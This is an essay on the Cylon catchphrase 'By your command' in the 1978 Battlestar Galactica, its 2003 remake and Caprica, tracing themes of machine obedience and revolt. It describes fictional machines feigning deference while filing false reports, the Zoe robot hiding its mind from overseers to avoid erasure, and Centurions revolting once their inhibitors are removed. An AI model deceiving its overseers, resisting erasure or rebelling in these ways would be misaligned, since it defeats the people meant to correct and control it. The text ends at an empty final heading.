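# "By your command": the Cylon reply in Battlestar Galactica and its use for obedient, dangerous machines

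## What the phrase meant in the 1978 series

"By your command" is the Cylon Centurions' stock reply to a superior's order in *Battlestar Galactica*, an American television series that Glen A. Larson created and ABC broadcast in 1978 and 1979. The Centurions are robot foot soldiers in chrome armour, with a single red eye that moves from side to side in the visor. In the original series, an alien race built the Cylons. Ronald D. Moore's remake, which began with a miniseries in December 2003, and its prequel *Caprica* used the phrase again, but made humans the builders of the Cylons.

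The original series begins near the end of a thousand-year war between the Cylons and the Twelve Colonies, the planets where humans live. The Cylons offer peace through a human politician named Baltar, but the offer is a trap. Cylon fighters attack the human fleet as it gathers for the armistice, and others bomb the Colonies. One large warship, the battlestar *Galactica*, escapes, and its commander, Adama, leads some 220 ships of survivors in search of Earth, which they know only from ancient writings. ABC showed the three-hour pilot on September 17, 1978. Larocque (1994), in *Battlestar Galactica Frequently Asked Questions*, counts 17 episodes, the last shown on April 29, 1979, after the network decided the ratings did not justify the expense.

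### Who gives the order and who answers

According to the entry *By your command* in Battlestar Wiki, a fan-written encyclopaedia, Centurions use the phrase to accept an order from another Centurion, from the Imperious Leader who rules the Cylons, or from some other authority. *The Gun on Ice Planet Zero*, a two-part story of October 1978 by Sloan, Bellisario and Larson, contains a plain example. A Cylon garrison on a frozen planet operates a giant energy cannon under an officer named Vulpa. When a patrol of human fighters comes into range, Vulpa tells the crew to fire as targets bear. The gunner answers "By your command" and calls for a lock on the target, another Centurion confirms the lock, and Vulpa says "Fire". The beam destroys the craft of a cadet who had flown closer to look at the light.

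The humans in the same scenes ignore orders or argue with them. Starbuck, the pilot in charge of the patrol, orders the two remaining cadets to turn back, but both ignore him and dive at the gun. One dies and the Cylons capture the other. Later Adama orders Starbuck to collect the members of a task force. Starbuck says "Aye aye", the human counterpart of the Cylon reply, then protests that there must be some mistake, because most of them are criminals. Adama reminds him that he has his orders, and Starbuck says "Aye aye" again.

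Nor do the Centurions use their own formula every time. A patrol leader whom Vulpa tells to leave no survivors simply repeats "No survivors". (The exact wording of this episode needs a little caution. Arden (2018), in *Battlestar Galactica Transcripts*, took down the dialogue mainly by ear and followed the longer version that Universal cut for syndication in 1980, so ABC's viewers may not have heard every line.)

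The series has three ranks above the ordinary Centurions. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Command Centurion*, officers of that name command outposts and basestars, the large Cylon warships. One of them, Vulpa, wears gold armour that marks his seniority. The IL-series, who rank above them, are robed administrators with transparent, cone-shaped heads. They are cleverer than Centurions and have personalities. The most prominent is Lucifer, second-in-command on Baltar's basestar. The Imperious Leader is at the top, and he too is replaceable. When the first one dies in the pilot, a successor takes the throne and explains that his predecessor "was programmed at a time when our Empire was less capable of tolerance". *The Different Versions of the Battlestar Galactica Pilot Episode* (Larocque, 1996) transcribes the scene in full.

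*The Young Lords* (Bellisario, Lupo and Playdon), an episode of November 19, 1978, shows most of this chain of command. Specter, an early IL-series model, runs a garrison in a castle on a remote planet. He reports by screen to Baltar, who by then commands a basestar for the Cylons, and he gives orders to Centurions. One of his first orders is to move the fuel dump inside the moat, close to the castle walls, and the Centurion replies, "By your command". The order is a poor one because a family of human children has been raiding the garrison, and when Starbuck crashes nearby and joins them, he builds his plan of attack around the fuel that now sits against the wall.

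The Centurions in this episode can foresee trouble. One asks Specter what will happen if the human pilot evades the patrol, but drops the subject when Specter replies, "Impossible." The children then wipe out the patrol that captured Starbuck and take him away. The Centurion who reports this begins with "By your command" before receiving any order, so the phrase also serves as a salute.

Specter himself ends calls to Baltar with the phrase, but from him it is weaker evidence of obedience. By the second call he has lost his prisoner, yet he tells Baltar that his troops are repairing the man's injuries so that they can torture him. He adds that it is an honour to serve so illustrious a commander and signs off with "By your command". Lucifer is suspicious because Specter keeps ordering rifles and bombs for a planet whose whole population is supposed to be dead, and he remarks that false reports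 are not beyond Specter's programming. Baltar laughs and accuses Lucifer of jealousy. Specter is not in revolt, since he goes on hunting Starbuck as Baltar wishes, but his deference is an outward show that need not reflect what he wants or will do. An IL-series Cylon may say the phrase only out of politeness, whereas a Centurion who says it then carries out the order.

### The voice

Part of the difference is audible, because the Centurions' lines went through an EMS Vocoder 2000. Battlestar Wiki's *Cylons (TOS)* names Michael Santiago as the actor who spoke them. A vocoder splits speech into frequency bands, measures how loud each band is from moment to moment, and applies those levels to an electronic tone. The tone's pitch replaces the speaker's, but the words stay intelligible because the pattern of loud and soft bands distinguishes one vowel or consonant from another.

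Listeners normally hear reluctance, enthusiasm or irony in a speaker's pitch. A Centurion cannot use pitch, as a human sergeant can, to say "yes, sir" and mean the opposite. The wording also hides the speaker's attitude, since it attributes the act to the commander's order and leaves out the speaker. The higher Cylons kept ordinary voices. Patrick Macnee voiced the Imperious Leader, and Jonathan Harris gave Lucifer a refined, rather wounded manner. Lucifer sounds as if he has opinions about his orders. He tells Baltar that serving him will be a pleasure, and he mutters a swear word when Specter flatters Baltar.

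In the pilot, Captain Apollo, Adama's son, describes the machines similarly. He says they think faster than humans but are "not as individual", and that about the only advantage humans have is their ability to do something unexpected.

The Centurions do show some personality. One of those carrying the injured Starbuck complains that humanoids "are not well constructed". According to Battlestar Wiki, the final episode of the sequel, *Galactica 1980*, has Centurions who consult a manual and vote when they cannot agree, and one, Cyrus, who shows loyalty and freedom of choice. But that episode dates from May 1980, a year after the original series ended, and the Centurions in the original had shown little of this.

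### The reptiles who built them

In the broadcast pilot, Apollo explains where the machines came from to Boxey, a small boy in his care, on the planet Carillon. Boxey asks why people do not just turn the machines off, and then asks, "Why did we make them?" "We didn't", says Apollo. A race of reptiles called Cylons made them. The reptiles decided that the human body was the most practical form in the system and copied it, making the machines bigger and stronger, with exchangeable parts. The reptiles died off thousands of "yahrens" (years) ago, and the machines kept the name. Boxey wonders whether humanity's own drones might take over. Apollo says that his people are careful not to make them that intelligent or independent, then jokes that Boxey's robot dog has been listening closely.

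The reptiles may well be left over from an earlier design. Larocque traces the Cylons from lizards in armour, through cyborgs, to the robots that finally appeared. In a May 1978 script, the scene between Apollo and Boxey was about prejudice and hatred and did not mention the Cylons' origin.

The series gives two accounts of what happened to the builders. Apollo says only that they died off. In "War of the Gods", broadcast in January 1979, Baltar is a prisoner of the humans when he meets Count Iblis, a devil-like stranger whose voice he recognises as the Imperious Leader's. He tells Iblis that the Cylons were once a race of beings "who allowed themselves to be overcome by their own technology", and dates this to a thousand yahrens ago, when the war with the humans began. His date does not match Apollo's, and "overcome" could mean anything from a massacre to a slow surrender of control. Still,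 the original series does include something like a takeover by machines, though its victims were reptiles and it was over before the story starts.

More definite versions come from outside the broadcast episodes. A later television-film cut of "Experiment in Terra" adds that the Imperious Leader had a "slight error" in its programming and that its creation turned the robots into exterminators. In the Berkley novelisations, a Cylon's rank depends on how many brains it has. A Centurion starts with one and the Leader has three. Lucifer in those books is a machine that the Cylons built, not a true Cylon. In novels by Richard Hatch, who played Apollo, Iblis engineers the Cylons from reptilian and human genetic material. Battlestar Wiki lists that version under a separate continuity.

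### Baltar, a human whom Centurions obey

Humans did not build these Centurions, so a human needs some other authority to command them, and being human is not enough. When the captured Starbuck tells the Centurions carrying him to take it easy, he gets only the remark about how badly humanoids are built, and when he answers back, a Centurion orders him to be silent. But they do obey Baltar, who is also human, and Battlestar Wiki lists him among those they answer with "By your command".

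Baltar's authority comes from the Imperious Leader, and the pilot shows that he has little without the Leader's backing. Baltar has betrayed the Colonies in return for a promise that the Cylons will spare his own colony. Among the ruins, he tells two Centurions to carry out their orders, and they turn and march off. Soon afterwards, the Leader tells him that the bargain has changed and that no human can be left alive. Baltar is slow to realize that this includes him. One Centurion pulls back his head and another draws a blade.

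In the cinema release, the Centurion then kills Baltar. In the broadcast version, the Leader interrupts with "No, not now, Centurion", and the Centurion sheathes its blade. John Colicos, who played Baltar, said Larson had decided to keep the character. According to Jerry Zabel, a fan whom Larocque quotes, the production didn't reshoot the moment but ran the film of the Centurion drawing its weapon backwards and dubbed a new line for the Leader. Both versions therefore use the same footage of the Centurion, and whether Baltar lives depends on the Leader's order.

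The next Leader finds Baltar useful because he can predict where the fleeing humans will go, and gives him a basestar "entirely under your command". In the following episode, Lucifer assures Baltar that he will have the most capable Centurions in the Empire. From then on, Cylons carry out Baltar's orders, but he holds the post by appointment, and his Cylon deputy questions his judgement.

The Centurions who burn the Colonies are following orders, and so is the gun crew on the ice planet. The first Leader wants every human dead, while the second at least talks of a truce, and the same soldiers would serve either policy. They are dangerous to the fleet without disobeying anyone, because neither Leader, nor Baltar, is on its side.

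### How the two origin stories merged

Many people nevertheless remember the 1978 Cylons as robots built by humans. In *Frakin’ Cylontastic*, a post on the Oxford University Press blog about the word "Cylon" and the fan slang derived from it, Peters writes that humans created the Cylons to do unpleasant chores and that the Cylons then rebelled. He next correctly dates the word to the pilot of September 17, 1978, and only then turns to "the new show". But the origin he describes comes from the remake, and a reader would think it applied to both series. The post is playful, and its discussion of slang doesn't depend on who built the robots.

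Brock University's wiki page *Battlestar Galactica (2003)* wrongly describes Larson's version as the story of humans trying to avoid eradication by "their creation, the Cylons". SF Encyclopedia's *Battlestar Galactica* is more ambiguous. It describes the remake as beginning, like the original, with a surprise attack on humanity by "their former Robot servants". This may mean only that both versions begin with a surprise attack, but readers could easily take it to mean that the attackers were humanity's former servants in both.

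The remake reused the names and the opening catastrophe, which probably accounts for most of the confusion. The way the original circulated probably added to it. Apollo's talk with Boxey runs for nearly two minutes in the broadcast pilot, but only fifteen seconds on the home video, which Larocque calls the most widely available commercial version. That cut is too short to include most of what he says about the reptiles. Syndicated reruns kept the whole scene. *Mission Galactica: The Cylon Attack*, a film that Universal assembled from later episodes, has a new opening narration that describes a war between humanoids and "a race of machines" but omits who made them.

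## How the remake brought the phrase back, and who is being obeyed

Moore's early script for the remake did not contain "By your command". His friend Breen Frazier, a writer on *Roswell*, asked how he could call the new show *Battlestar Galactica* without it. Moore then made the phrase the last spoken line of the miniseries, according to Battlestar Wiki, which takes the story from the show's *Official Companion*. He added it only in the final draft, according to the wiki's *Miniseries, Analysis*. The Sci Fi Channel broadcast the miniseries in two parts on December 8 and 9, 2003.

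Many fans already doubted that the new show deserved the name. In Moore's version, humans had built the Cylons, and Starbuck and Boomer, both men in 1978, were women. Edward James Olmos, who plays Adama in the remake, received so much angry mail that he publicly advised devoted fans of the original not to watch. The miniseries contains other reminders of the old series. *Galactica* is about to become a museum, and its exhibits include a Centurion and a basestar of the 1978 design. Children in a park wear Centurion masks and wave toy swords, and the old theme music returns as the Colonial anthem. These are relics and toys within the story, but the closing line comes from the Cylons who have just destroyed the Colonies.

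### The scene at Ragnar Anchorage

Some Cylons in the remake have biological bodies and pass for human. They come in twelve models, each with many copies, and when one copy dies its mind passes into a new body. A copy of Number Six, the model played by Tricia Helfer, seduces the scientist Gaius Baltar and uses him to get into the Colonies' defence computers. A copy of another model, Leoben Conoy, poses as an arms dealer until Adama sees through him and beats him to death with a flashlight.

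Aaron Doral, a public relations man aboard *Galactica*, may be a third. Baltar needs someone to blame for a Cylon device on the ship, so he accuses Doral and invents a test result as evidence. Colonel Tigh, Adama's second-in-command, leaves Doral with food and water at Ragnar Anchorage, a weapons depot in the atmosphere of a gas giant. Radiation there makes Cylons ill but does not affect humans. *Galactica* and the civilian ships then fight their way out and jump, or travel instantaneously, to a distant region of space.

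The last scene returns to the depot, as Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *Reflecting on the reimagined 2003 “Battlestar Galactica” miniseries, Part 2* (2021) describes. Doral is pale and sweating, as Leoben was, so Baltar's invented charge was true. Two metal Centurions blow the lock off the doors, and several copies of Six, Leoben and Doral come in to free him. Doral tells them that the humans were preparing to jump a long way. A Leoben argues that the Cylons must find and destroy the humans, or they will return one day for revenge. A Six and the others agree that revenge is human nature. Doral worries that the search could take years.

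Another Cylon then walks down the ramp alone. She has the face of Sharon Valerii, the *Galactica* pilot whose call sign is Boomer. Viewers last saw Sharon in the pilots' common area, giving a cookie to a boy she had rescued. The dialogue in Battlestar Wiki's *Miniseries, Night 2* ends with this Cylon telling the others, "Don't worry. We'll find them", and Number Six replying, "By your command."

Grace Park, who plays Sharon, says in an interview quoted by Battlestar Wiki that when she first read the script she did not understand the weight of the phrase, "which outed Sharon". After a second reading, she asked Moore why he had switched the character, and he told her that it had always been like this. The plan to make Sharon a Cylon therefore probably predates the line that closes the scene. For viewers who remembered the 1978 series, the line also confirmed what they were seeing, since it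 was the Cylon soldiers' stock reply.

The metal Centurions at Ragnar do not speak. Moore instead has one Cylon who looks and sounds human say their old reply, "By your command," to another.

### Whether Sharon gives orders

Sharon has not commanded anything. She reassures the others, and her "we" includes them in the task. In the later series, the humanoid Cylons have no equivalent of the Imperious Leader and decide by consensus. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek therefore objects that the line makes little sense, since the Sharon model has no more authority than any other. Viewers in December 2003 could not have known that, but even in this scene, the Cylons had been reaching agreement by talking before Sharon came in.

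Moore soon drew on this exchange in *Battlestar Galactica Series Bible* (Moore, 2003), a guide for the writers of the weekly series, which he dated December 17, eight days after the second part aired. He wrote that Cylon society and its hierarchies were "as yet undeveloped", but "Clearly there is some kind of hierarchy", because Sharon makes a statement and another Cylon answers "By your command". He told the writers to avoid giving the Cylons any familiar form of government or culture, or a hive mind like that of the Borg, the linked cyborgs of *Star Trek*. He thought Cylons were frightening because they were individuals yet shared a connection that humans could not imagine.

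Moore had added the line after a friend missed hearing it, but here he treats it as evidence of how Cylons live, much as a viewer would. The passage is a good guide to what the writers thought the broadcast scene had committed them to, but it reveals little about any plan behind the line.

In the same document, Moore supposes that Cylons can send each other data without speaking. If they talk anyway, he reasons, they must prefer speech as a "polite" convention between sentient beings, and have codes of conduct that make them civilised in their own minds. Moore does not connect this idea to the phrase, but it suggests that Six's reply could simply be good manners. Specter used the phrase in a similar way in 1978, when he signed off his misleading reports to Baltar.

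Helfer, who plays all the copies of Six, did not know whom she was supposed to be obeying. She discusses the scene with the journalist Marc Bernardin in a December 2018 podcast, transcribed on Battlestar Wiki as *Miniseries, Night 2 (Battlestar Galacticast)*. She recalls asking at the time whether she was saying the line to Boomer, and whether Boomer was the boss. The answer was no. She remembers thinking, "Well then, who am I saying it to?" and does not say that anyone told her.

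The way the scene was filmed probably didn't help. To put several copies of the same actor into one shot, the crew filmed it in pieces, and the actors delivered their lines to tennis balls on stands. Helfer says that everyone in the scene comes off as "a little bit robotic" and that it was not their best acting. A humanoid Cylon can put respect or irony into her voice, which the 1978 Centurions couldn't do through a vocoder. But since Helfer had no clear idea of the relationship she was playing, her delivery does little to show which meaning is right.

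She was recalling this fifteen years later, and she does not identify who said no. But if she is right, someone on the production said Sharon was not in charge, and Moore inferred a hierarchy from the same two lines after the broadcast. The people making the show had probably not decided who was in charge when they filmed the scene.

Bernardin explains the line less charitably. He calls it and Boxey, the boy Moore carried over from the original, the two "sour notes" in the miniseries, and both strike him as callbacks that pander to the old audience. He finds the phrase "untethered to the rest of the reality of the show", though he understands the wish to appease people who were upset that Starbuck and Boomer were now women. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek likewise says the remake falters when it forces in pieces of the original for their own sake.

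Frazier's part in the story supports much of this criticism. The phrase entered the script because the old series had used it, and nobody has given a plot reason for it. But that explains only why Moore included the line. In the finished scene, one Cylon still says it to another, and the audience has to make sense of it.

Battlestar Wiki offers a reading that would remove the conflict with consensus. It suggests that the phrase may be less an acknowledgement of an order than an affirmation, comparable to "So say we all" among the humans. The humans use those words as Christians use "amen". Shortly before the scene at Ragnar, a priest says them at a funeral for the crew and the survivors mutter them back. Adama, unhappy with the response, shouts the words again and again until the whole crowd is roaring them. (Olmos improvised the repetition.)

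Sharon's promise would suit a response of this kind because it states a purpose the group already shares. A ritual answer would not be out of character for the Cylons either, because they are religious too. In Moore's guide, they believe in a single God who values love above all else.

The wording weakens this reading, because a person who says "So say we all" claims a share in the decision, while a person who says "By your command" leaves it to somebody else. The comparison would be more convincing if all the Cylons at Ragnar spoke together, as the humans do at the funeral, but accounts differ on whether they do. An unanswered question on Battlestar Wiki attributes the phrase to the Leobens, Dorals and Sixes, and Bernardin remembers it as the line that "everybody says at the end". But the dialogue on the same page gives it to Number Six alone. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek describes one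 Six turning to Sharon, and Moore, who wrote the scene, mentions a single Cylon answering. The evidence for one speaker is better, and one Cylon replying to another sounds much less like a congregation.

The scene therefore best supports a weak version of Moore's reading, that Six defers to Sharon because Sharon has some standing. Sharon arrives last and alone. The others have been worrying about how long the search will take, and she ends the discussion with a promise. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek understandably wonders whether the miniseries was setting her up as a new Imperious Leader.

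But the scene would also make sense if Sharon's model had the last word only on finding the fleet, and did not rule the Cylons in general. Another copy of Sharon is aboard *Galactica*, so her model has an obvious reason to lead this hunt. Nobody on screen says this, but it would be compatible with both the consensus of the later series and the "no" that Helfer remembers. The arrangement would also have no obvious human counterpart, which is what Moore wanted from his writers.

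### "Colonial Day" and *Razor*

According to Battlestar Wiki, a Number Six also says the phrase in "Colonial Day", the eleventh episode of the first season, but it is barely audible. The entry does not identify whom she is answering. Most viewers would miss the line, so it was unlikely to clear up the confusion left by the miniseries. It may have been just another nod to the old show.

Metal soldiers say the phrase again in *Razor*, a television film that the Sci Fi Channel broadcast on November 24, 2007. The main story follows Adama's son Lee in his first weeks as commander of *Pegasus*, a second battlestar that survived the destruction of the Colonies. While he searches for a missing science team, outdated Cylon fighters attack the ship. They belong to the Guardians, Centurions left over from the first war between humans and Cylons, some forty years earlier. The other Cylons scrapped that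 model of Centurion, but the Guardians escaped. They stayed with the first hybrid, a product of early Cylon experiments on human captives, and the other Cylons now know of them only from old stories.

The Guardians look much like the Centurions of 1978, although the production created them with computer graphics instead of putting actors in suits. The film and its accompanying short web episodes also brought back a golden commander, a rank that viewers of the original would have recognised from Vulpa's armour. When one of these old machines says "By your command", it is again a soldier speaking within a chain of command, so viewers don't need to guess at Cylon manners or a particular model's standing.

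But their obedience no longer serves the Cylons who attacked the Colonies, and it doesn't serve humans either. The Guardians have kept to their post for four decades, out of contact with other Cylons. Adama concludes that they are still pursuing the old experiments and have taken the science team as new subjects. Lee's officers have to board the Guardians' basestar to get the survivors out, and one officer, Kendra Shaw, stays behind to destroy it with a nuclear warhead.

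Shaw's own history involves obedience among humans. She had served under Admiral Cain, an earlier commander of *Pegasus*, who shot her own executive officer for refusing an order to attack a Cylon force that had proved unexpectedly strong. Later, when Cain was taking civilians from the ship *Scylla* to fill out her crew, Shaw fired the first shot in a massacre of the people aboard.

*Razor* also has a Number Six who uses the human formula, "So say we all". She is living on *Pegasus* under the name Gina Inviere when Cain calls on the crew to take revenge for the Colonies. The crew chants the phrase, and Gina joins in a little awkwardly. She later helps Centurions board the ship.

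## From service to revolt in the remake and Caprica

In the remake's chronology, the first Cylon to say "by your command" says it to the people who built it. The scene is in the pilot of *Caprica*, which came out on DVD in April 2009 and aired on Syfy on January 22, 2010. The story is set 58 years before the Cylons destroy the Colonies.

### The robot in the demonstration

Daniel Graystone, a rich technologist on the planet Caprica, loses his teenage daughter, Zoe, when a suicide bomber destroys a train. She has left behind an avatar, a copy of herself in a virtual world, with her personality and memories. Graystone's company is meanwhile developing a combat robot called the U-87 for the government. Some time after the bombing it fails a test badly. The project is late and over budget, and a rival named Tomas Vergis has invented the one part the robot lacks, a "meta-cognitive processor".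 As Battlestar Wiki explains, Graystone realises that he could bring Zoe back by putting the avatar into a robot, but he needs Vergis's processor for that as well. He gets a gangster, Sam Adama, to steal it. (Sam is the uncle of the boy who will one day command *Galactica*.)

Wiki Caprica's *Pilot* gives the order of the next scenes. Graystone installs the processor and transfers the avatar. The robot works for a few minutes, calls him "Daddy" and collapses. When he looks for the avatar in the virtual world, she has gone. According to Green, in *Caprica (Pilot)*, Graystone had made no backup, so he reprograms the processor and demonstrates it, in the same body, to the defence ministry. The robot completes its live-fire exercise and reports, "Program completed by your command." Joan Leyte, the secretary of defence, tells Graystone he has won the contract and asks what the machine is called.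 He says it is a Cylon, a "Cybernetic Lifeform Node".

The robot telephones Zoe's best friend, Lacy, only after the test, and reveals that Zoe's memories have survived. Nobody has loaded the avatar a second time, so she was almost certainly inside the robot during the test. None of the observers know this. Leyte believes she is buying a weapon, and Graystone believes the transfer failed. In the next episode, "Rebirth", Graystone knows that the only working Cylon contains the disc that held the avatar, but he still does not suspect that she is conscious inside the robot.

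It is harder to tell whether Zoe herself speaks the line. Graystone had reprogrammed the processor, and the robot might report at the end of a test without any involvement from her. Or Zoe may be pretending to be a machine, as she does in later episodes to hide from her father's technicians. If so, the line is pure deference, and it convinces the officials because they expect a robot to talk that way.

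The word that did give her away, "Daddy", was added late. In the commentary transcribed in Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:Caprica pilot*, the makers recall that the robot had no dialogue in that scene until editing. One of them explains "by your command" as part of a tradition in their pilots of referring back to "the golden oldies". The motive was therefore much the same as for the last line of the miniseries, but the phrase fits this scene better, because the machine is reporting to people who have just given it an order.

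Zoe does not stay in service for long. The government wants 100,000 Cylons, and Graystone, under pressure to deliver them, decides to wipe the processor and copy it, even if that erases what is left of his daughter. Zoe tries to escape, and the robot body is wrecked. The recovered machine shows no higher intelligence and apparently has nobody like Zoe inside. Vergis, who has by then taken over the firm, mass-produces it as a fighting drone. According to Battlestar Wiki, "By your command" comes into regular use at that point.

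### Serge, who found it stiff

The Graystones also own Serge, a round robot butler with one camera eye. He rolls through the house on a single ball, fetches drinks and runs the security system. When asked whether he could use the Cylon reply himself, Serge said that it was an option but sounded "a little stiff". The exchange probably took place on Twitter, where Syfy ran an account in Serge's name. Welford (2010) noted in *Caprica* that he seemed very happy to answer questions.

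Serge has an easier manner but is no less obedient. Gizmodo's *Is Serge's Twitter Offering Caprica Teases?* quotes him saying that he cannot refuse an order from the Graystones, even one to injure them. He also says that he recognised Zoe in the robot and has kept quiet because she told him to. In a deleted scene described in Battlestar Wiki's *Serge*, he also helps her set up a wireless link from the robot to the virtual world. Serge obeys Zoe because she is family too, even though this means hiding from Daniel what Daniel would most want to know.

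These answers were publicity and the deleted scene never aired, so both are weaker evidence than the broadcast episodes. In the episodes, Serge is clever but not fully sentient, and he never revolts. When armed intruders break into the house, he gives them fifteen seconds to leave and calls the authorities, and one of the intruders shoots him.

### The first war

Moore had outlined the revolt in his 2003 guide for the writers, years before *Caprica*. In his version, the Cylons start as simple robots. Humans give them increasingly powerful artificial intelligence, use them for dangerous work such as mining, and then make them soldiers in the armies of the twelve colonies. The Cylons become faster, smarter and more independent until they are self-aware, and then they rebel. In the war, each side comes to believe it can survive only by annihilating the other. The Cylons learn to break into computers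 and networks, so the humans return to simpler technology. They build fighters that need human pilots and battlestars with standalone computers no more advanced than an Apple II. The colonies, which had often fought each other, unite for the first time.

An armistice requires the Cylons to leave for a world of their own. Both sides are supposed to send a representative to a station in deep space. After a few early messages the Cylons stop taking part, and for forty years only the human representative turns up.

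Moore hardly explains here why the Cylons rebel. He goes straight from self-awareness to rebellion without mentioning a grievance, a demand, a leader or the first order a Cylon refused. Self-awareness alone can't explain the war, since a machine that knows it exists might bargain with its owners, run away or go on mining. He also doesn't say why the Cylons return after forty years to kill everyone. The nearest thing to a reason is in their religion, which holds that those who oppose love and bring evil into God's creation must be destroyed.

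In the prequel *Caprica*, each colony is a separate nation with enemies among the others. The makers say in their commentary that people used Cylons as soldiers against other colonies, and that the uprising grew out of that conflict. If several colonies had Cylon armies, the machines may well have been destroying each other over quarrels they had no stake in.

Later episodes of the remake made the Cylons' grievance clearer. Brad Templeton's *Surviving a robot uprising*, a 4brad blog post from shortly before the series ended, sums up the backstory as it then stood. The first war was a response to slavery, and the Centurions already believed in one God. They passed this belief on to the "Final Five", a group of humanoid Cylons whom the other models were forbidden to discuss, and agreed with them to create more Cylons with biological bodies. This replaced Moore's 2003 idea that the Cylons had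 remodelled themselves on humans.

*Caprica* also changes the order of events in Moore's guide, where robots work first and become self-aware later. In the series, the first Cylon that works properly has a human girl's mind from the start, and the mindless ones come after her. The Cylons' uses also come in a different order, as Graystone designs them for combat and only later persuades his board that they could be tireless servants in every household.

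### Inhibitors and "Six of One"

The humanoid Cylons turned on the Final Five, as Templeton recounts, and enslaved and modified the Centurions, the machines that had wanted them. The Centurions who serve them are newer than the chrome soldiers of the first war, and each has a "telencephalic inhibitor", a module that restricts its higher thought. They do not speak, so they never say "By your command", and their masters simply expect them to act.

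"Six of One", which the Sci Fi Channel broadcast on April 11, 2008, shows how much the masters rely on this. The trouble begins when the Raiders, the Cylons' living fighter craft, which lack inhibitors, break off an attack on the human fleet because they sense that members of the Final Five are aboard. Cavil, a copy of Number One, wants to "reconfigure" the Raiders, meaning lobotomise them, and calls them "tools not pets".

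Battlestar Wiki's *Six of One* describes the vote. The Ones, Fours and Fives support the plan, while the Twos, Sixes and Eights oppose it. The Threes could have broken the tie, but the others had already deactivated that whole model. Boomer, the Sharon who had served on *Galactica*, breaks it by voting against her fellow Eights, becoming the first Cylon to vote against her own model. The Fours then start operating on the Raiders.

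Natalie, a Six who leads the opposition, goes to a table where Cavil is sitting with two Fours and two Fives and asks them to change their minds. They refuse, and she calls in Centurions. Cavil tells the Centurions to leave. They stay where they are. Natalie explains that her side has had their inhibitors removed, to which Cavil says, "Say what?!" The Centurions object to what he is doing to the Raiders, and they shoot everyone at the table except Natalie's party. (The dead can wake in new bodies, so this is less final than it would be among humans.)

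The Centurions had their own reason to revolt, since the Fours were cutting into the minds of other machines much as somebody had once restricted theirs. Once freed, they went on to act as a faction in their own right and joined an uneasy alliance with the humans and Natalie's side, which suggests that they had not merely changed commanders. The revolt itself could still be read that way, because Natalie summoned them and they killed exactly the people who stood in her way. The short account in GamesRadar+, where she calls them in and "they gun down her opponents", would fit that reading.

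Sources differ on how much the Centurions understood before their inhibitors were removed. Templeton calls them "aware but inhibited" and thinks their slavery was perhaps more extreme than anything humans had imposed, while according to Battlestar Wiki the inhibitor prevented higher brain functions. If it blocked only action, the silent Centurions of the earlier seasons were conscious prisoners, whereas if it blocked thought, they had no grievance until it was removed. The speed with which they take sides in "Six of One" suggests they may have been conscious all along, but they could also have formed their opinion in the hours after the operation.

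The series also does not explain why anyone would build soldiers with higher functions and then suppress them. Perhaps the Centurions need considerable intelligence to fight well, and their makers could not give them that intelligence without also giving them the capacity to object.

### Why obedient machines kill people

In "False Labor", a *Caprica* episode of October 2010, the Cylon does what its user wants. Sam Adama, an enforcer for a crime syndicate, takes it along to deal with a rival after a clash in which a comrade died. It kills the rival's gang and reports, "Mission accomplished, by your command." Jevon Phillips, in the Los Angeles Times' *'Caprica' recap* (2010), called the attack "easy, ruthless and efficient" and found the line ominous. The danger came from the man giving the orders, so a more loyal machine would not have saved anyone. Red-Eye, a Centurion in the 1978 series,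 is a close parallel. It wakes in a wrecked ship, sees a local gang boss called Lacerta, says "By your command" and, according to Battlestar Wiki, obeys him from then on.

The first war has a different cause, a change in the machines' own aims, so a decent commander no longer helps. The Raiders are a milder case. They were built to attack humans, but they stop when they find something they care about more. This saves the fleet, though it is dangerous for the Cylons who were counting on them to attack.

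The inhibited Centurions are dangerous because of the module that restrains them. While it is in place, a Centurion that agrees with Cavil behaves the same way as one that would gladly shoot him, so years of good service give him no warning. He also depends on nobody else having access to the modules. Natalie doesn't need to persuade the Centurions to mutiny, because they do so once she has the modules removed.

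These causes can work together, as they do at Cavil's table, where a rival leader frees soldiers who have views of their own. Zoe fits none of them very well, because her aims haven't changed and no module compels her. The people at the demonstration are wrong about who is in the robot.

### Slaves who keep slaves

Scholars have mostly studied the Cylons as servants with a grievance. King and Hutnyk (2009), in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Gaius Baltar*, read the remake alongside Karl Marx's account of Louis Bonaparte's seizure of power in France. They describe the Cylons as machines that people created for enslavement and mundane labour, and they see the machines' return as a picture of colonialism repeating itself. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics require a robot not to harm a human, to obey humans unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself as far as the other laws permit. King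 and Hutnyk also consider these laws part of a colonising project, so that "it is no surprise that Cylons must resist".

The backstory supports them on slavery, but Asimov's laws are a poor match for the machines that *Caprica* later showed. Graystone sells the U-87 to a defence ministry as a weapon, and Serge says he would injure his own family if they told him to. Both must obey, but neither is bound by the ban on harming people that overrides obedience in Asimov's laws. The Colonies wanted servants who would do anything, and a Cylon that followed those laws would have been useless to Sam Adama.

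King and Hutnyk also notice a class system among the Cylons, with the Centurions at the bottom as soldiers who have no power to decide and "just follow orders". Their chapter leaves out the fourth season, which they were still watching. An episode from that season, "Six of One", supports their account of the class system but shows that the Centurions' superiors had imposed this lack of choice on them. That strengthens the colonial reading, because the humanoid Cylons owe their existence to a slave revolt and now run a slave army. Cavil describes the Centurions as "tools not pets", as a human mine owner might have described Cavil's own forebears before the first war.

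Religion matters more than labour to Lamarche, in *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica*, an essay published in the SFRA Review in 2025. Zoe belonged to a monotheist movement whose militant wing bombed the train, and her avatar keeps her personality, attachments and biases, including her faith. Lamarche argues that this one young woman's avatar became the framework for the Cylons, and that their strict division of the world into good and evil later served to justify genocide. (The essay's larger concern is with the prejudices that developers may build into real AI.)

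Moore's guide supports the last step, since its Cylons believe that God's enemies must be destroyed. The scenes give less support to the idea that they inherited this belief from Zoe. In the robot, she wants to stay hidden, get off Caprica and avoid erasure, and the machine that goes into mass production after her escape attempt no longer shows any sign of her. The Cylons in "Six of One" don't share a single rigid code either, since they split three models against three over whether it is right to lobotomise a Raider. 4brad mentions that the faith could also have reached them from a human priestess on Caprica, in which case the Centurions were converted by preaching.

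## Jokes, fandom and talk about AI

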